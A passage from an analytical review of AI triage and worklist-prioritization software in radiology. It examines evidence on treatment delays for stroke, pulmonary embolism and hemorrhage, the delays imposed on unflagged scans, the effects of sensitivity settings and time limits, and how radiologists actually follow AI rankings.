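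### Stroke alerts sent to the treating team

A randomized trial in Houston provides stronger evidence that an AI alert can speed up treatment. The alert went to the phones of the whole stroke team, so nobody had to wait for a radiologist's report. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, studied 243 patients at four hospitals. All had a blocked large vessel in the brain and underwent thrombectomy, in which a specialist removes the clot through a catheter.

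Every hospital began without alerts from Viz.ai's software, and the hospitals switched them on one at a time, about six weeks apart, in what is called a stepped-wedge design. The order was random except that the main academic hospital went last. At most points in the trial some hospitals had the alerts and others did not, which helps separate the software's effect from gradual improvements in stroke care.

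The time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), from a median of about 100 minutes. Adjusting for the passage of time hardly changed the estimate but widened the interval to 0.5 to 22.1 minutes. The trial also randomized only four hospitals, which is few for this design. A modest gain is likely, but its size is uncertain.

The gain may have come from the app's other effects rather than its image analysis. The app also let the team view scans and message each other, and staff knew that colleagues could see how quickly they responded. To separate these effects, a hospital would have to install the app without the AI. Treatment with clot-dissolving drugs did not get significantly faster, perhaps because doctors can give those drugs without knowing whether a large vessel is blocked.

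Patients' recovery did not clearly improve. After 90 days, 42% of patients treated while the alerts were in use could live independently, compared with 32% of those treated before. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0, which allows for anything from serious harm to a very large benefit. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that some earlier studies found less disability when treatment began 15 minutes sooner, so a benefit from starting 11 minutes sooner is plausible, but this trial was too small to detect it.

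Mortality, however, fell from 31% to 13%, a highly significant difference but too large for 11 minutes to explain. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, without the adjustments used for treatment times, and the later patients had less brain damage on their first scans and somewhat fewer carotid artery blockages. The trial also included only patients who received thrombectomy, so it excluded anyone whose blockage both the software and the doctors missed.

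Combining studies of the same software doesn't settle the question. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software*, a meta-analysis, found faster treatment but no significant change in deaths (relative risk 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.41). With the software, patients were 1.31 times as likely to be independent after 90 days (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.75). These results are encouraging, but the studies compared patients before and after hospitals adopted the software, and stroke care was improving anyway.

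### Embolism patients before and after AI

A 2026 study of lung embolism found no benefit to patients from software that alerts radiologists to suspected emboli. Michelle Li of Yale University presented the study at a meeting of the American Roentgen Ray Society, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026). Her team compared emergency patients from 2017 to 2019 with patients from 2020 to 2022, when the software's alerts popped up in the worklist. All 484 patients had emboli in one of the two most dangerous risk categories.

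Reports took just over an hour on average both before and after AI was introduced. Hospital stays lasted 5.9 days before and 6.1 days after, and patients' later breathing problems were similar. Times to blood thinners and to clot removal or dissolution did not change significantly, although both differences were close to significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08).

Since the software didn't speed up the reports, this comparison can't show whether faster reports help. The study's comparison of day and night patients is more informative. Reports took about half an hour during the day and two hours at night, but the two groups had similar breathing scores afterward. Li concluded that report speed is probably not what limits recovery.

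That is reasonable for these patients, but the evidence is weak. Li's team devised the breathing score itself, and nobody had validated it. Patients who arrive at night may also differ from those who arrive during the day. No patients died in either period, which is surprising in a group this sick. If patients had to survive long enough to receive a score, the study could not have detected lives saved.

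Alerts can change an embolism patient's care without changing the worklist. In *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team*, software alerted a specialist team to emboli and signs of heart strain in patients across a network of hospitals. The number of patients transferred for specialist care rose from 36 before the software to 72 in its first year and 75 in its second. Procedures to remove clots through a catheter rose from 10 to 18 and then 28. The share of transferred patients who had the procedure fell slightly in the first year, from 28% to 25%, so that year's rise in procedures came from transferring more patients. These increases could mean that doctors had previously overlooked patients who needed this care, or that they were now treating patients who would have recovered without it.

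### From flag to treatment

After the software flags a scan, a radiologist reports it, the treating doctor hears the result, and treatment begins. Prioritization shortens only the wait for the report, so its value in speeding treatment depends on how much of the total delay that wait accounts for. The step that causes the most delay differs by condition.

| Condition | Typical wait for the report | What probably limits the total |
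|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer on a chest X-ray | About 2 of the 46 days to diagnosis | CT, clinic appointments and further tests |
| Stroke from a blocked large vessel | Short, and the team may act before the written report | Assembling the team and preparing the patient |
| Brain hemorrhage in an emergency | Often an hour or more | The report in some hospitals, treatment in others |
| Suspected lung embolism | Often about an hour | Often not the report, since blood thinners can start before the scan |
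| Unsuspected lung embolism in an outpatient | Hours to days | The report, then reaching the patient |

In stroke, most of the delay comes after the scan. Before the alerts in Houston, the median time from the start of the CT to the start of thrombectomy was 85 minutes. Hospitals can shorten this period without AI. *Effect of Workflow Improvements on Time to Endovascular Thrombectomy*, based on a Dutch registry, associated sharing images through the cloud with a saving of 8 minutes, assessing patients in the treatment room with about 13, and letting either the neurologist or the specialist who removes the clot decide, instead of requiring both, with about 19. These estimates come from comparisons between hospitals, not randomized trials, but they are similar in size to the gain from the Houston alerts.

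Patients who first arrive at a hospital that can't perform thrombectomy have to be transferred, which adds another delay. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a review, describes a study by Field and colleagues in which transfers became 37 minutes faster after hospitals adopted Viz.ai's alerts. That is more than three times the saving in the Houston trial, which excluded transferred patients. The 37-minute figure comes from a before-and-after study, but there is more time to save when two hospitals have to coordinate.

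For hemorrhage, the step that delays care most probably varies from patient to patient. Someone on blood thinners may need a reversal drug as soon as a doctor knows about the bleed, so an earlier report could prevent further bleeding. A patient with a small, stable bleed may need only observation, so getting the report an hour earlier changes little. None of the hemorrhage studies follows each patient from flag to report to treatment, so they don't show how often an earlier flag led to earlier care.

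Prioritization can help most with emboli that nobody suspected. At the cancer center that Topff's team studied, software cut the median wait for these scans from more than five days to 87 minutes. Treatment could not begin during that wait because nobody knew about the embolus. The study did not measure patient outcomes, but the delay that the software removed was far longer than any of the others.

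Once the report is ready, someone still has to reach an outpatient who may have gone home. AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, a report from an imaging informatics meeting, describes a workflow in which the radiologist and the CT technologist told outpatients they had an embolism and could have them escorted directly to the emergency department. The average time to arrival there fell from 4.6 hours to 1.8. The comparison covered only 50 patients, and the new workflow combined AI with a change in what staff did after the AI flagged a case.

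## What happens to cases the software ranks low

At the cancer center that Topff's team studied, the four emboli that the software missed waited between 21 hours and almost nine days. Most of that delay came from a backlog that predated the software. The question for patients like these is how much longer a low rank makes them wait.

A low ranking can harm a patient in two ways. The radiologist may read the scan later than in first-in, first-out (FIFO) order, or may read it less carefully because the software found nothing. Time stamps are enough to measure the delay, but to detect less careful reading, someone has to look at the images again, and few researchers have done that.

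### Delays in a simulated Hamburg hospital

The most detailed account of the delays comes from a computer simulation in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020). The team recorded when staff at Hamburg's university hospital took and reported 1,408 chest X-rays over two separate weeks, and a radiologist labeled the findings on another 600. They used these data to simulate 11,000 days of work, or about a million X-rays.

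In one version of the simulation, X-rays were read in the order they arrived (first in, first out, or FIFO). In the others, software checked each X-ray for eight findings, and the worklist was sorted by how urgent two radiologists had ranked those findings, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) first and foreign objects last. X-rays on which the software found nothing went to the bottom.

The table gives the average report turnaround in minutes, followed by the longest.

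| Finding | FIFO | AI, few false alarms | AI, more sensitive | AI with a time limit | Perfect software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 80.1 / 890 | 35.6 / 1,178 | 36.7 / 1,293 | 38.5 / 979 | 30.3 / 320 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 80.5 / 932 | 54.6 / 2,144 | 63.5 / 2,120 | 53.2 / 1,357 | 45.4 / 1,016 |
| Foreign object | 80.4 / 930 | 80.6 / 2,093 | 80.5 / 2,094 | 80.3 / 1,357 | 80.7 / 2,053 |
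| Normal | 80.2 / 940 | 113.9 / 2,093 | 101.8 / 2,094 | 114.4 / 1,412 | 131.5 / 2,087 |

When the software was set to raise few false alarms, the average turnaround for pneumothorax fell by more than half, but the longest turnaround rose from about 15 hours to almost 20. At that setting, the software missed 18% of pneumothoraces.

The longest time is a single worst case, so it shows how long a delay can get but not how often long delays happen. The averages suggest that most missed pneumothoraces were still read reasonably soon. If the radiologist reached the correctly flagged ones in about 30 minutes, as with perfect software, then the missed 18% must have averaged about an hour, which is still less than the 80 minutes under FIFO. The software probably moved most of those X-rays up the list because it flagged something else on them, such as fluid. The patients in danger are those with no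 other abnormality, whose X-rays the software therefore classes as normal.

Some of the long waits come from the ranking order itself. Even with perfect software, the longest turnaround for a foreign object more than doubled, because foreign objects ranked last among the findings. Baltruschat and colleagues cite a misplaced catheter as an example of a finding that needs immediate action. The "foreign object" category presumably includes catheters, since half the hospital's X-rays showed a foreign object. If so, the ranking put some urgent cases near the bottom by design. It also didn't account for severity, so a small effusion went ahead of a large area of collapsed lung tissue.

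The simulation may understate the worst delays because it cleared the whole worklist every 24 hours, which many departments can't do. The software was also trained mainly on outpatients' X-rays, and the researchers expected it to be less accurate on Hamburg's inpatients.

### Why a more sensitive setting did not help

Missing fewer findings may not shorten the longest delays, even if missed findings cause them. When Baltruschat's team used a setting at which the software missed only 5% of the cases of each finding, the longest turnaround for pneumothorax rose again, from 1,178 to 1,293 minutes.

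The reason is false alarms. At the less sensitive setting, each of the eight checks wrongly flagged 5% of X-rays without the finding. At the more sensitive setting, the false-positive rate was 20% for pneumothorax, 72% for a mass and 78% for foreign objects. If the errors are independent, about a third of normal X-rays would get at least one false flag at the less sensitive setting, and 99% would at the more sensitive one. If the software still missed a pneumothorax at the more sensitive setting and flagged nothing else on that X-ray, the X-ray would be behind almost everything else on the list.

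The software also still missed 5% of pneumothoraces, or about 1,900 of the 38,000 expected in a million X-rays at Hamburg's prevalence. Any of these could arrive at a bad time. The more sensitive setting reduced the number of missed cases but left each one worse off. It also made the ranking less useful for other patients. For example, the average turnaround for pleural effusion rose from 54.6 to 63.5 minutes.

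Hospitals face the same choice with commercial tools. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) compared three settings of Annalise's chest X-ray software in Greater Manchester. The study used 1,282 X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer to count how many each setting missed, and 13,802 consecutive X-rays ordered by family doctors to measure how much of the worklist each would flag.

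| Findings that trigger a flag | Share of family doctors' X-rays flagged | Cancers left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.8% | 118 of 1,282 |
| 32 | 21.6% | 53 of 1,282 |
| 41 | 37.9% | 35 of 1,282 |

The clinicians chose the middle setting. The most sensitive one would have caught 18 more of the 1,282 cancers but flagged well over a third of the worklist. The software ran in the background without affecting care, so the study has no waiting times for the 53 patients. The study also included only cancers that the original report had described as abnormal, so the software may do worse on subtler cancers.

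### A limit on waiting

A maximum-wait rule worked better in Hamburg. It gave the highest priority to any X-ray that had waited longer than a set time, whatever the software had found. The longest turnaround for pneumothorax fell from 1,178 to 979 minutes, while the average rose by only about three minutes. The rule works because it doesn't require anyone to know which X-rays the software got wrong.

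Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that the rule keeps the longest turnaround as short as under FIFO. That is roughly true for pneumothorax, but the longest turnaround for pleural effusion was still 1,357 minutes, compared with 932 under FIFO. A shorter limit would not necessarily fix this because, as they note, if the limit is too short, every X-ray ends up with the highest priority and the ranking no longer has any effect.

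For the same reason, a time limit is least useful where waits are longest. At Guy's and St Thomas', a large London hospital trust, CT reports took an average of 4.5 days in 2022 and sometimes more than 20 (Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues, 2025, *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*). A one-day limit there would probably move a large share of the worklist to the front. The trust could set a one-week limit instead, but an unflagged embolus could then wait a week.

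### Patients waiting for a normal result

Normal X-rays made up 31% of the Hamburg sample, and their average turnaround rose by 34 minutes. This delay can matter even though a normal scan shows nothing urgent. A patient in the emergency department may need the report before a doctor will send them home, and they occupy a bed until it arrives. The simulation ended at the report, so it doesn't measure how many discharges would be late.

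More accurate software would make the delays for normal X-rays worse. They waited longest with perfect software, because it moved none of them up by mistake. A worklist manager with data on which patients are waiting to leave could make an exception for them, but the triage software has only the images.

Many normal scans belong to people who are still in the hospital. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* covered 1,054 chest X-rays in Singapore. The software ranked 415 of them as normal. Only 149 of the 1,054 came from outpatients, so at least 266 of the normal ones came from the emergency department or the wards. Normal X-rays did not wait longer in that study, because reporting sped up for every category. According to the paper, however, departments with fewer radiologists may choose to put off normal and nonurgent scans, which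 would then wait longer.

### Twelve seconds for a normal X-ray

The Singapore study also suggests that radiologists spend less time on scans the software has ranked low. Eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital first reported the X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. At least four weeks later, they reported the same X-rays from a list the software had sorted into critical, urgent, nonurgent and normal. The median time from opening the image to finishing the report fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for X-rays in the normal category, and from 3 minutes to just under 2 for critical ones.

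Twelve seconds is very little time to examine a chest X-ray and sign a report on it, but much of the reduction in time must come from a second change. In the AI session, the radiologists had to use a tool that drafted the report from the software's findings and asked them to accept or reject each one. A normal X-ray had no findings to review, so its report was nearly complete when they opened it. The times without AI seem to be in whole minutes, which makes the size of the reduction uncertain.

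The researchers did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows whether the faster reports missed more. Radiologists added a finding that the software had not suggested in 33 of the 1,054 reports, and the researchers take this as a sign that the radiologists were still looking for themselves. That is fair, but 33 could be nearly all of the findings the software missed or only a small share. The same radiologists had already reported the same X-rays without AI, so the researchers could have checked by reviewing any finding that appeared only in the first report.

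Breast radiologists in Germany also spent less time on mammograms that software tagged as normal than on the rest, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The paper presents this as a better use of their time, and it may well be.

*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study of head CTs in which radiologists' median read time was 1 minute 5 seconds longer when the software had missed a hemorrhage, which suggests that they were not rushing through those scans. But the study relied mainly on the radiologists' own reports to identify hemorrhages, so it would have largely left out any that they overlooked because the software had raised no flag.

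### Rare findings are easier to miss

Psychology research gives a reason to expect radiologists to read unflagged scans less carefully. People who search images for a target miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The usual explanation, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner and inspect less of each image. They also become less willing to call a doubtful mark a target.

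Practicing radiologists seem to be affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists at an urban hospital over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in ordinary work.

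The two conditions differed in setting as well as prevalence. One was routine clinical work and the other was a test, and people may try harder in a test. Evans and colleagues think motivation should have been higher when the patients seemed real, but interruptions and workload would have been higher too. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no prevalence effect in a laboratory task, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

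Sorting a worklist splits it into scans where the finding is common and scans where it is rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 head CTs, hemorrhage appeared in one in 20 scans overall, about one in three flagged scans, and one in 172 unflagged scans. A radiologist who learns this from experience has good reason to expect no hemorrhage in an unflagged scan.

These experiments did not use AI-sorted lists, so how strongly this affects reading on such lists is unknown. The effect could be weaker on a real worklist because radiologists usually look for many things at once. A head CT with no hemorrhage, for example, may still show a tumor or a stroke. New flagged scans also arrive throughout the day, so radiologists don't necessarily read the unflagged ones in one long run.

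### Scans read late in the shift

A scan that moves down the list may also reach the radiologist at a worse point in the shift. Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, examined 2.9 million scans read by radiologists working remotely for one company. Reviewers found major errors in 4,294 of them, or 0.15%. The errors came an average of nine hours into the shift and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours.

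Hanna and colleagues also link errors to workload, since shifts with a major error averaged 119 scans, compared with 68 for shifts overall. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a shift with more scans has more chances for an error, even if the risk per scan stays the same. Shift sizes varied widely (a standard deviation of 60 scans), so a constant risk per scan would produce an average of about 121 scans in shifts with errors, close to the 119 observed.

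Other studies also find more errors late in the day, though the differences are small in absolute terms. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainees in which major discrepancies between the trainee's reading and the final one rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours of long shifts. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites rates of 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight for MRI scans and CTs of blood vessels. But *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found that supervisors corrected reports no more often at night than by day at a hospital that had a lighter night workload and required rest before and after night shifts.

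Fatigue must have only a tiny effect on most unflagged scans, because they don't move far down the queue. A delay of four minutes, as in the 80% example from queueing theory, or even 34 minutes, as in Hamburg, barely changes how tired the radiologist is. Fatigue could matter more on a weekend shift that begins with 60 or 70 scans already waiting, when the unflagged ones may be read at the end of a long day. But some scan has to be read last under any system, and it is better for that to be one that is probably normal.

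### Reversing the order of a million mammograms

The largest test of reading order, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), found no effect on how many cancers radiologists detect. In England, two people read every screening mammogram, usually in batches of about 35. If both read a batch in the same order and become less alert as they go, both will be least alert for the same women at the end. The study tested having one reader go through the batch backward.

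A trial of 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centers randomly assigned each batch to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they read in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.02 percentage points lower with opposite orders to 0.04 higher, which rules out all but a small effect. At most centers the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centers where they couldn't.

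The trial also showed why reversing the order made no difference. Individual readers were as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first. They did raise fewer false alarms as they went on, and the share of women they asked to come back for more tests fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the 40th case.

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for readers to tire. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, therefore used the trial's data to follow readers through up to 200 mammograms without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours. They also counted cancers found in the three years after screening, to tell how many the readers had missed. Sensitivity did not fall, even though average reading time dropped from 74 to 55 seconds. Readers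 can therefore speed up without missing more cancers, although this reduction of about a quarter is much smaller than Singapore's 90%.

In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which the 2024 paper discusses, cancer detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 mammograms in a session, while false alarms fell by 19%. The study could not rule out that radiologists had set difficult cases aside or that higher-risk women came earlier in the session.

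For AI worklists, the English results are good evidence that being 40th in line, or even 200th, does little harm in itself. They don't show whether radiologists miss more late in a long shift, because nobody was reading for ten hours. They are also weak evidence about the prevalence effect, because the order of a screening batch is unrelated to risk, and readers had no reason to think the last woman less likely to have cancer than the first. On a worklist sorted by AI, radiologists do have a reason to expect fewer abnormalities in the scans at the end. The risk to unflagged patients therefore comes more from what radiologists infer from the rank than from the wait itself, and it overlaps with automation bias.

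### Findings in unflagged scans

Few studies directly count the findings the software leaves unflagged, and even fewer also report how long those patients waited. The study from the cancer center with the five-day backlog reported both, but it had only four unflagged emboli.

In *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues (2026) examined 5,523 scans from a Dublin hospital. The scans were from the last four months of 2023, when Aidoc's software was checking for unsuspected emboli. Radiologists reported 35 of these emboli. The software flagged 21 and missed 11, and the other three were on scans it never analyzed.

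More than a fifth of the eligible scans never got a result from the software, which is a separate problem from accuracy. This happened largely because the hospital's system did not send most heart and neck angiograms to the software, which staff corrected only near the end of the study. An unanalyzed scan has no flag, so to a radiologist it can look the same as one the software has cleared.

The Dublin radiologists found all 14 emboli that the software did not flag, so they were still looking for emboli in unflagged scans. But the study used their reports as the standard, so its count excludes any embolus that both they and the software missed. O'Herlihy and colleagues don't report how long the 14 patients waited, but the wait was probably no longer than usual because the hospital's software alerted a trainee and did not reorder the list.

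The missing cases can greatly change a result. At Guy's and St Thomas', Ambrogio and colleagues ran the same company's software on 5,042 past scans, and it flagged 93. Radiologists reread those and a random sample of the unflagged scans. They confirmed 81 of the flags and found three emboli among the 106 usable scans in the sample. The paper gives a sensitivity of 96.4%, but this assumes that the roughly 4,800 unflagged scans nobody reread contained no emboli.

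If emboli were as common in all the unflagged scans as in the sample, about 140 of those scans would contain one, and the software's sensitivity would be 37%. That estimate rests on only three cases, too few to be reliable, and the number could be anywhere from about 30 to almost 400. Two of the three cases were also unusual. One was a chronic web, which an old clot can leave behind, and the other was a tumor growing into the artery. Counting only the third case gives about 46 missed emboli and a sensitivity of 64%, close to the 66% that the Dublin team found on the scans the software analyzed. The 96.4% figure is almost certainly too high.

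Nearly all negative AI results for incidental emboli are correct, mainly because these emboli are rare. In Dublin, 99.8% of negative results were correct even though the software missed a third of the emboli it had a chance to find. If it had never flagged a scan, 99.3% would still have been correct. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for practicing radiologists, nevertheless advises that a negative result gives high confidence that there is no incidental embolus, because more than 99.9% of negative results are correct.

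Missed hemorrhages tend to be small. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, software at a Turkish hospital missed 14 of 235 hemorrhages. Most were thin or low-volume, but two were epidural hematomas, which can grow quickly. Sensitivity was lower at night (91.4%) than by day (94.8%). Fatigue doesn't affect software, so the patients or the scans must have differed.

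Unlike most studies, *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* reports what happened to patients. The software missed 11 hemorrhages after head injuries, ten of them in the mildest grade. The patient with the eleventh, who was 83, spent four days under observation and needed no procedure. Two of the other patients died in the hospital, one from a stroke 20 days after admission and one from a complication of COVID-19. These outcomes don't suggest that a later reading would have made a difference, but 11 patients are too few to rule out occasional serious harm.

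The worst outcome is that the software fails to flag an abnormal scan and the radiologist then reads it as normal, because changing its place in the worklist would not correct that error. *Incidental pulmonary embolism in patients with cancer* describes emboli that both the original report and the software missed, and that researchers found only when they reviewed the scans. Most studies have no way of finding such cases. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, for example, covered 3,902 head CTs, but the researchers did not recheck the 3,517 that two radiologists and all three programs had called negative.

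The software and radiologists don't often miss the same thing, at least when radiologists know they are being compared. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, the software alone missed seven emboli, radiologists alone missed 17, and the combination missed two. Radiologists with the software must therefore have caught at least five of the seven that it missed. To find out whether radiologists catch such misses in daily work, a hospital would have to reread a random sample of its unflagged scans. The delay is easier to measure because reports and time stamps already show how long each unflagged scan with a reported embolus or hemorrhage waited.

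## Whether radiologists read in the order they are given

Radiologists often read scans out of order, although the queueing models assume that they always take the one at the top of the list. The order they choose depends partly on how the software delivers its flags, and partly on habits and incentives that are much older than AI.

### One department, three kinds of flag

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, Bhalla and O'Connor (2021) commented on the closest thing to a direct test, a study by O'Neill and colleagues. That study introduced a commercial hemorrhage tool in a busy academic neuroradiology practice in three phases between September 2017 and March 2019. In the first phase, the tool showed pop-ups on the radiologists' side monitors. In the second, flagged scans were marked in the worklist, and in the third, the department used the marker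 to reprioritize them.

Waits also depend on how many scans are already in the queue, so O'Neill's team used queueing theory to adjust for queue length and compared each phase with scans from before the software was introduced. The adjusted figures are better understood as waits under a comparable workload than as actual waiting times.

O'Neill and colleagues found that neither the pop-up nor the marker had any effect. With reprioritization, flagged scans waited an adjusted 12.0 minutes, compared with 15.5 for unflagged ones. (The confidence interval printed for the unflagged scans doesn't contain their average, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.) The gain was largest for scans ordered as routine, as in most of the hospital studies of reporting time.

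How much this shows about radiologists depends on whether the software reordered the list or staff were told to take marked scans first. The abstract's phrase, "a marked examination for reprioritization", could mean either. The first is more likely, because Seyam and colleagues cite the study as a case of software actively reordering the list. This setup is fairly common. In Christoph Wald's department at Lahey Hospital, the AI and worklist companies linked their products so that flagged scans would go to the top, according to a case study from ACR (2021).

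If the list reordered automatically, radiologists could have produced the whole effect just by opening the next scan as usual. They need not have trusted the software more than when they were ignoring its pop-ups, or even noticed that a scan was flagged. If staff were told to move the scans, the result shows only that they followed a departmental rule, which is different from deferring to the software.

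The gap between 12.0 and 15.5 minutes is also smaller than it would be if radiologists always read flagged scans first. In the basic queueing model, unflagged scans wait 1 ÷ (1 − u) times as long as flagged ones, where u is the share of time the radiologists are busy. The observed ratio of about 1.29 would mean that they were busy only 22% of the time, which is implausible for a busy practice. The comparison is rough because the waits are adjusted and stat scans presumably stayed near the front with or without a flag. Still, it suggests that many flagged scans did not go straight to the front, or that radiologists did not always read the scan at the front next.

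The phases also came one after another. By the last one, the radiologists had used the software for longer and might have learned to trust it, so a marker could have worked better in 2019 than it did at first. A fairer test would assign a mode at random each week.

### Reordering and notification in 38 studies

A systematic review of 38 studies and 138,423 images by Momin, Cook and colleagues (*European Radiology*, 2025) found a much larger difference. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that turnaround in the review fell by 43.7% where the software actively reordered the worklist and by 7.6% where it only sent notifications, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01).

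Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the hospitals that reordered their lists may have differed from the others in ways that matter more than the reordering. The review itself found that outpatient settings and those with high prevalence gained the most. It also found average savings that varied widely by condition:

| Condition | Average reduction in turnaround |
|---|---|
| Brain hemorrhage | 4.3 min |
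| Lung embolism | 12.3 min |
| Stroke | 20.5 min |
| Chest diseases | 29.7 min |

Reordering tools would look far better than notification tools, even if the two kinds of flag worked equally well, if most of the reordering tools sorted outpatient chest X-rays and most of the notification tools checked for hemorrhage in emergency departments. Yi and colleagues give no breakdown that would rule this out. Comparing percentage reductions adds to the problem, because cutting turnaround by 90% or more is possible at a hospital with a backlog of several days but not at one that reads everything within 15 minutes.

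O'Neill's study avoids most of this because the same department used the same software throughout. The difference was 22%, about half the review's figure for reordering.

Some studies also don't fit the division well. Active reordering made little difference for emergency head CTs in Ginat's study, while markers in the worklist seem to have been enough in Rochester and at the cancer center with the backlog.

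So reordering the worklist probably works better than notification, on average, in the same department. But the sixfold difference in the review is too large for the mode of delivery alone to explain.

### When a score in the list is enough

The Seoul study has the most direct measurement of reading order. Its two radiologists, who did not know the study's purpose, saw AI scores beside the scans and chose their own order.

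*Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow* reports how closely reading order matched arrival order, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau fell from 0.61 before the software to 0.01 after. Given two scans from the same day, radiologists read the one that arrived earlier first about 80% of the time before the software and about half the time with it.

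That change is too large for the hemorrhages alone to explain. A typical day with the software had 12 scans, two of them with a hemorrhage. If the radiologists had read those two first and treated the other ten as before, tau would have fallen to roughly 0.4. A value near zero suggests that they read the scans in order of score, putting a 6 before a 3 even though a difference that small probably means very little. Nobody had reordered the list for these radiologists, yet they seem to have followed the software's ranking more completely than those in O'Neill's study did.

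The likely reason is the length of the queue. In Seoul, reports took most of a day or longer, so a radiologist had many scans to choose from. In O'Neill's practice, scans waited about a quarter of an hour. A radiologist there would often have had only a few to choose from, and a marker makes less difference in a short list. A score also ranks every scan, while a marker only separates a few from the rest. But the Seoul study involved only two people, whose habits may not be typical.

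### When radiologists check the flag first

Radiologists can also use a flag without automatically opening the flagged scan next. Aidoc has posted the results of a hospital study in which its software flagged 632 of 14,707 emergency head CTs. About 61% of the flags were correct. The software showed key images from each flagged scan in a small window, and radiologists used them to decide which scan to open next.

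Scans showing a new hemorrhage waited an average of 12.9 minutes before a radiologist opened them. Falsely flagged scans waited 16.2 minutes, slightly longer than the 15.7 minutes for unflagged scans. If the radiologists had treated every flag alike, correctly and falsely flagged scans would have waited equally long. They seem to have glanced at the previews of the falsely flagged scans, seen no hemorrhage, and gone back to the list.

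Another possible explanation is that emergency doctors phone about patients with a real hemorrhage, who are often visibly ill. Those calls would bring the scans forward even if nobody looked at the preview. The posted results don't include waits from before the software was introduced, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

Sorting the flags by eye would be useful if radiologists do it well. The earlier worked example, with a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, can show how much. An ignored flag simply leaves the scan among the unflagged ones, so the same formulas apply:

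| What the radiologist does | Average saving for diseased patients | Extra wait for a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every flag | 13.2 min | 4.3 min |
| Ignores half the flags at random | 6.0 min | 1.9 min |
| Ignores only the false alarms | 13.7 min | 2.4 min |

Radiologists who depart from the order carelessly lose more than half the benefit. Skipping only the false alarms keeps all of it and cuts the extra wait for patients the AI missed by almost half. The last row is a best case because it assumes the glance at the preview takes no time and is always right. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a faint bleed on a small preview puts that patient back in the ordinary queue. Regulators also don't intend the preview for diagnosis, and deciding that a flag is false is close to making a diagnosis.

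### Departures in 2.4 million readings

Radiologists were reordering their worklists long before software was available to do it. Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, analyzed 2.4 million readings by radiologists who each had a queue with a set order. The radiologists departed from that order by grouping similar scans and moving up the ones they expected to finish quickly. They did this more as they gained experience.

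Both habits made the radiologists slower, even though they sound efficient. Picking the quickest scans first slowed them the most. More experienced radiologists rearranged their lists more often but lost less time with each change.

A simple comparison could not have shown whether reading out of order slows radiologists down, because they may do it more when they are tired or have many hard cases, and they would read slowly at those times anyway. But scans were assigned to queues at random, so the contents of each queue varied by chance. One radiologist might have a second knee X-ray three places down, while another might have nothing worth skipping to. This variation changes how often radiologists depart from the order without changing how tired or capable they are.

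An instrumental-variable model uses only differences that arise by chance. In a made-up example, radiologists depart from the order for 40 of every 100 scans when chance puts a tempting scan in the queue, and for 20 of every 100 when it doesn't. If 100 scans take 200 seconds longer in total when there is a tempting scan, the 20 extra departures add ten seconds each.

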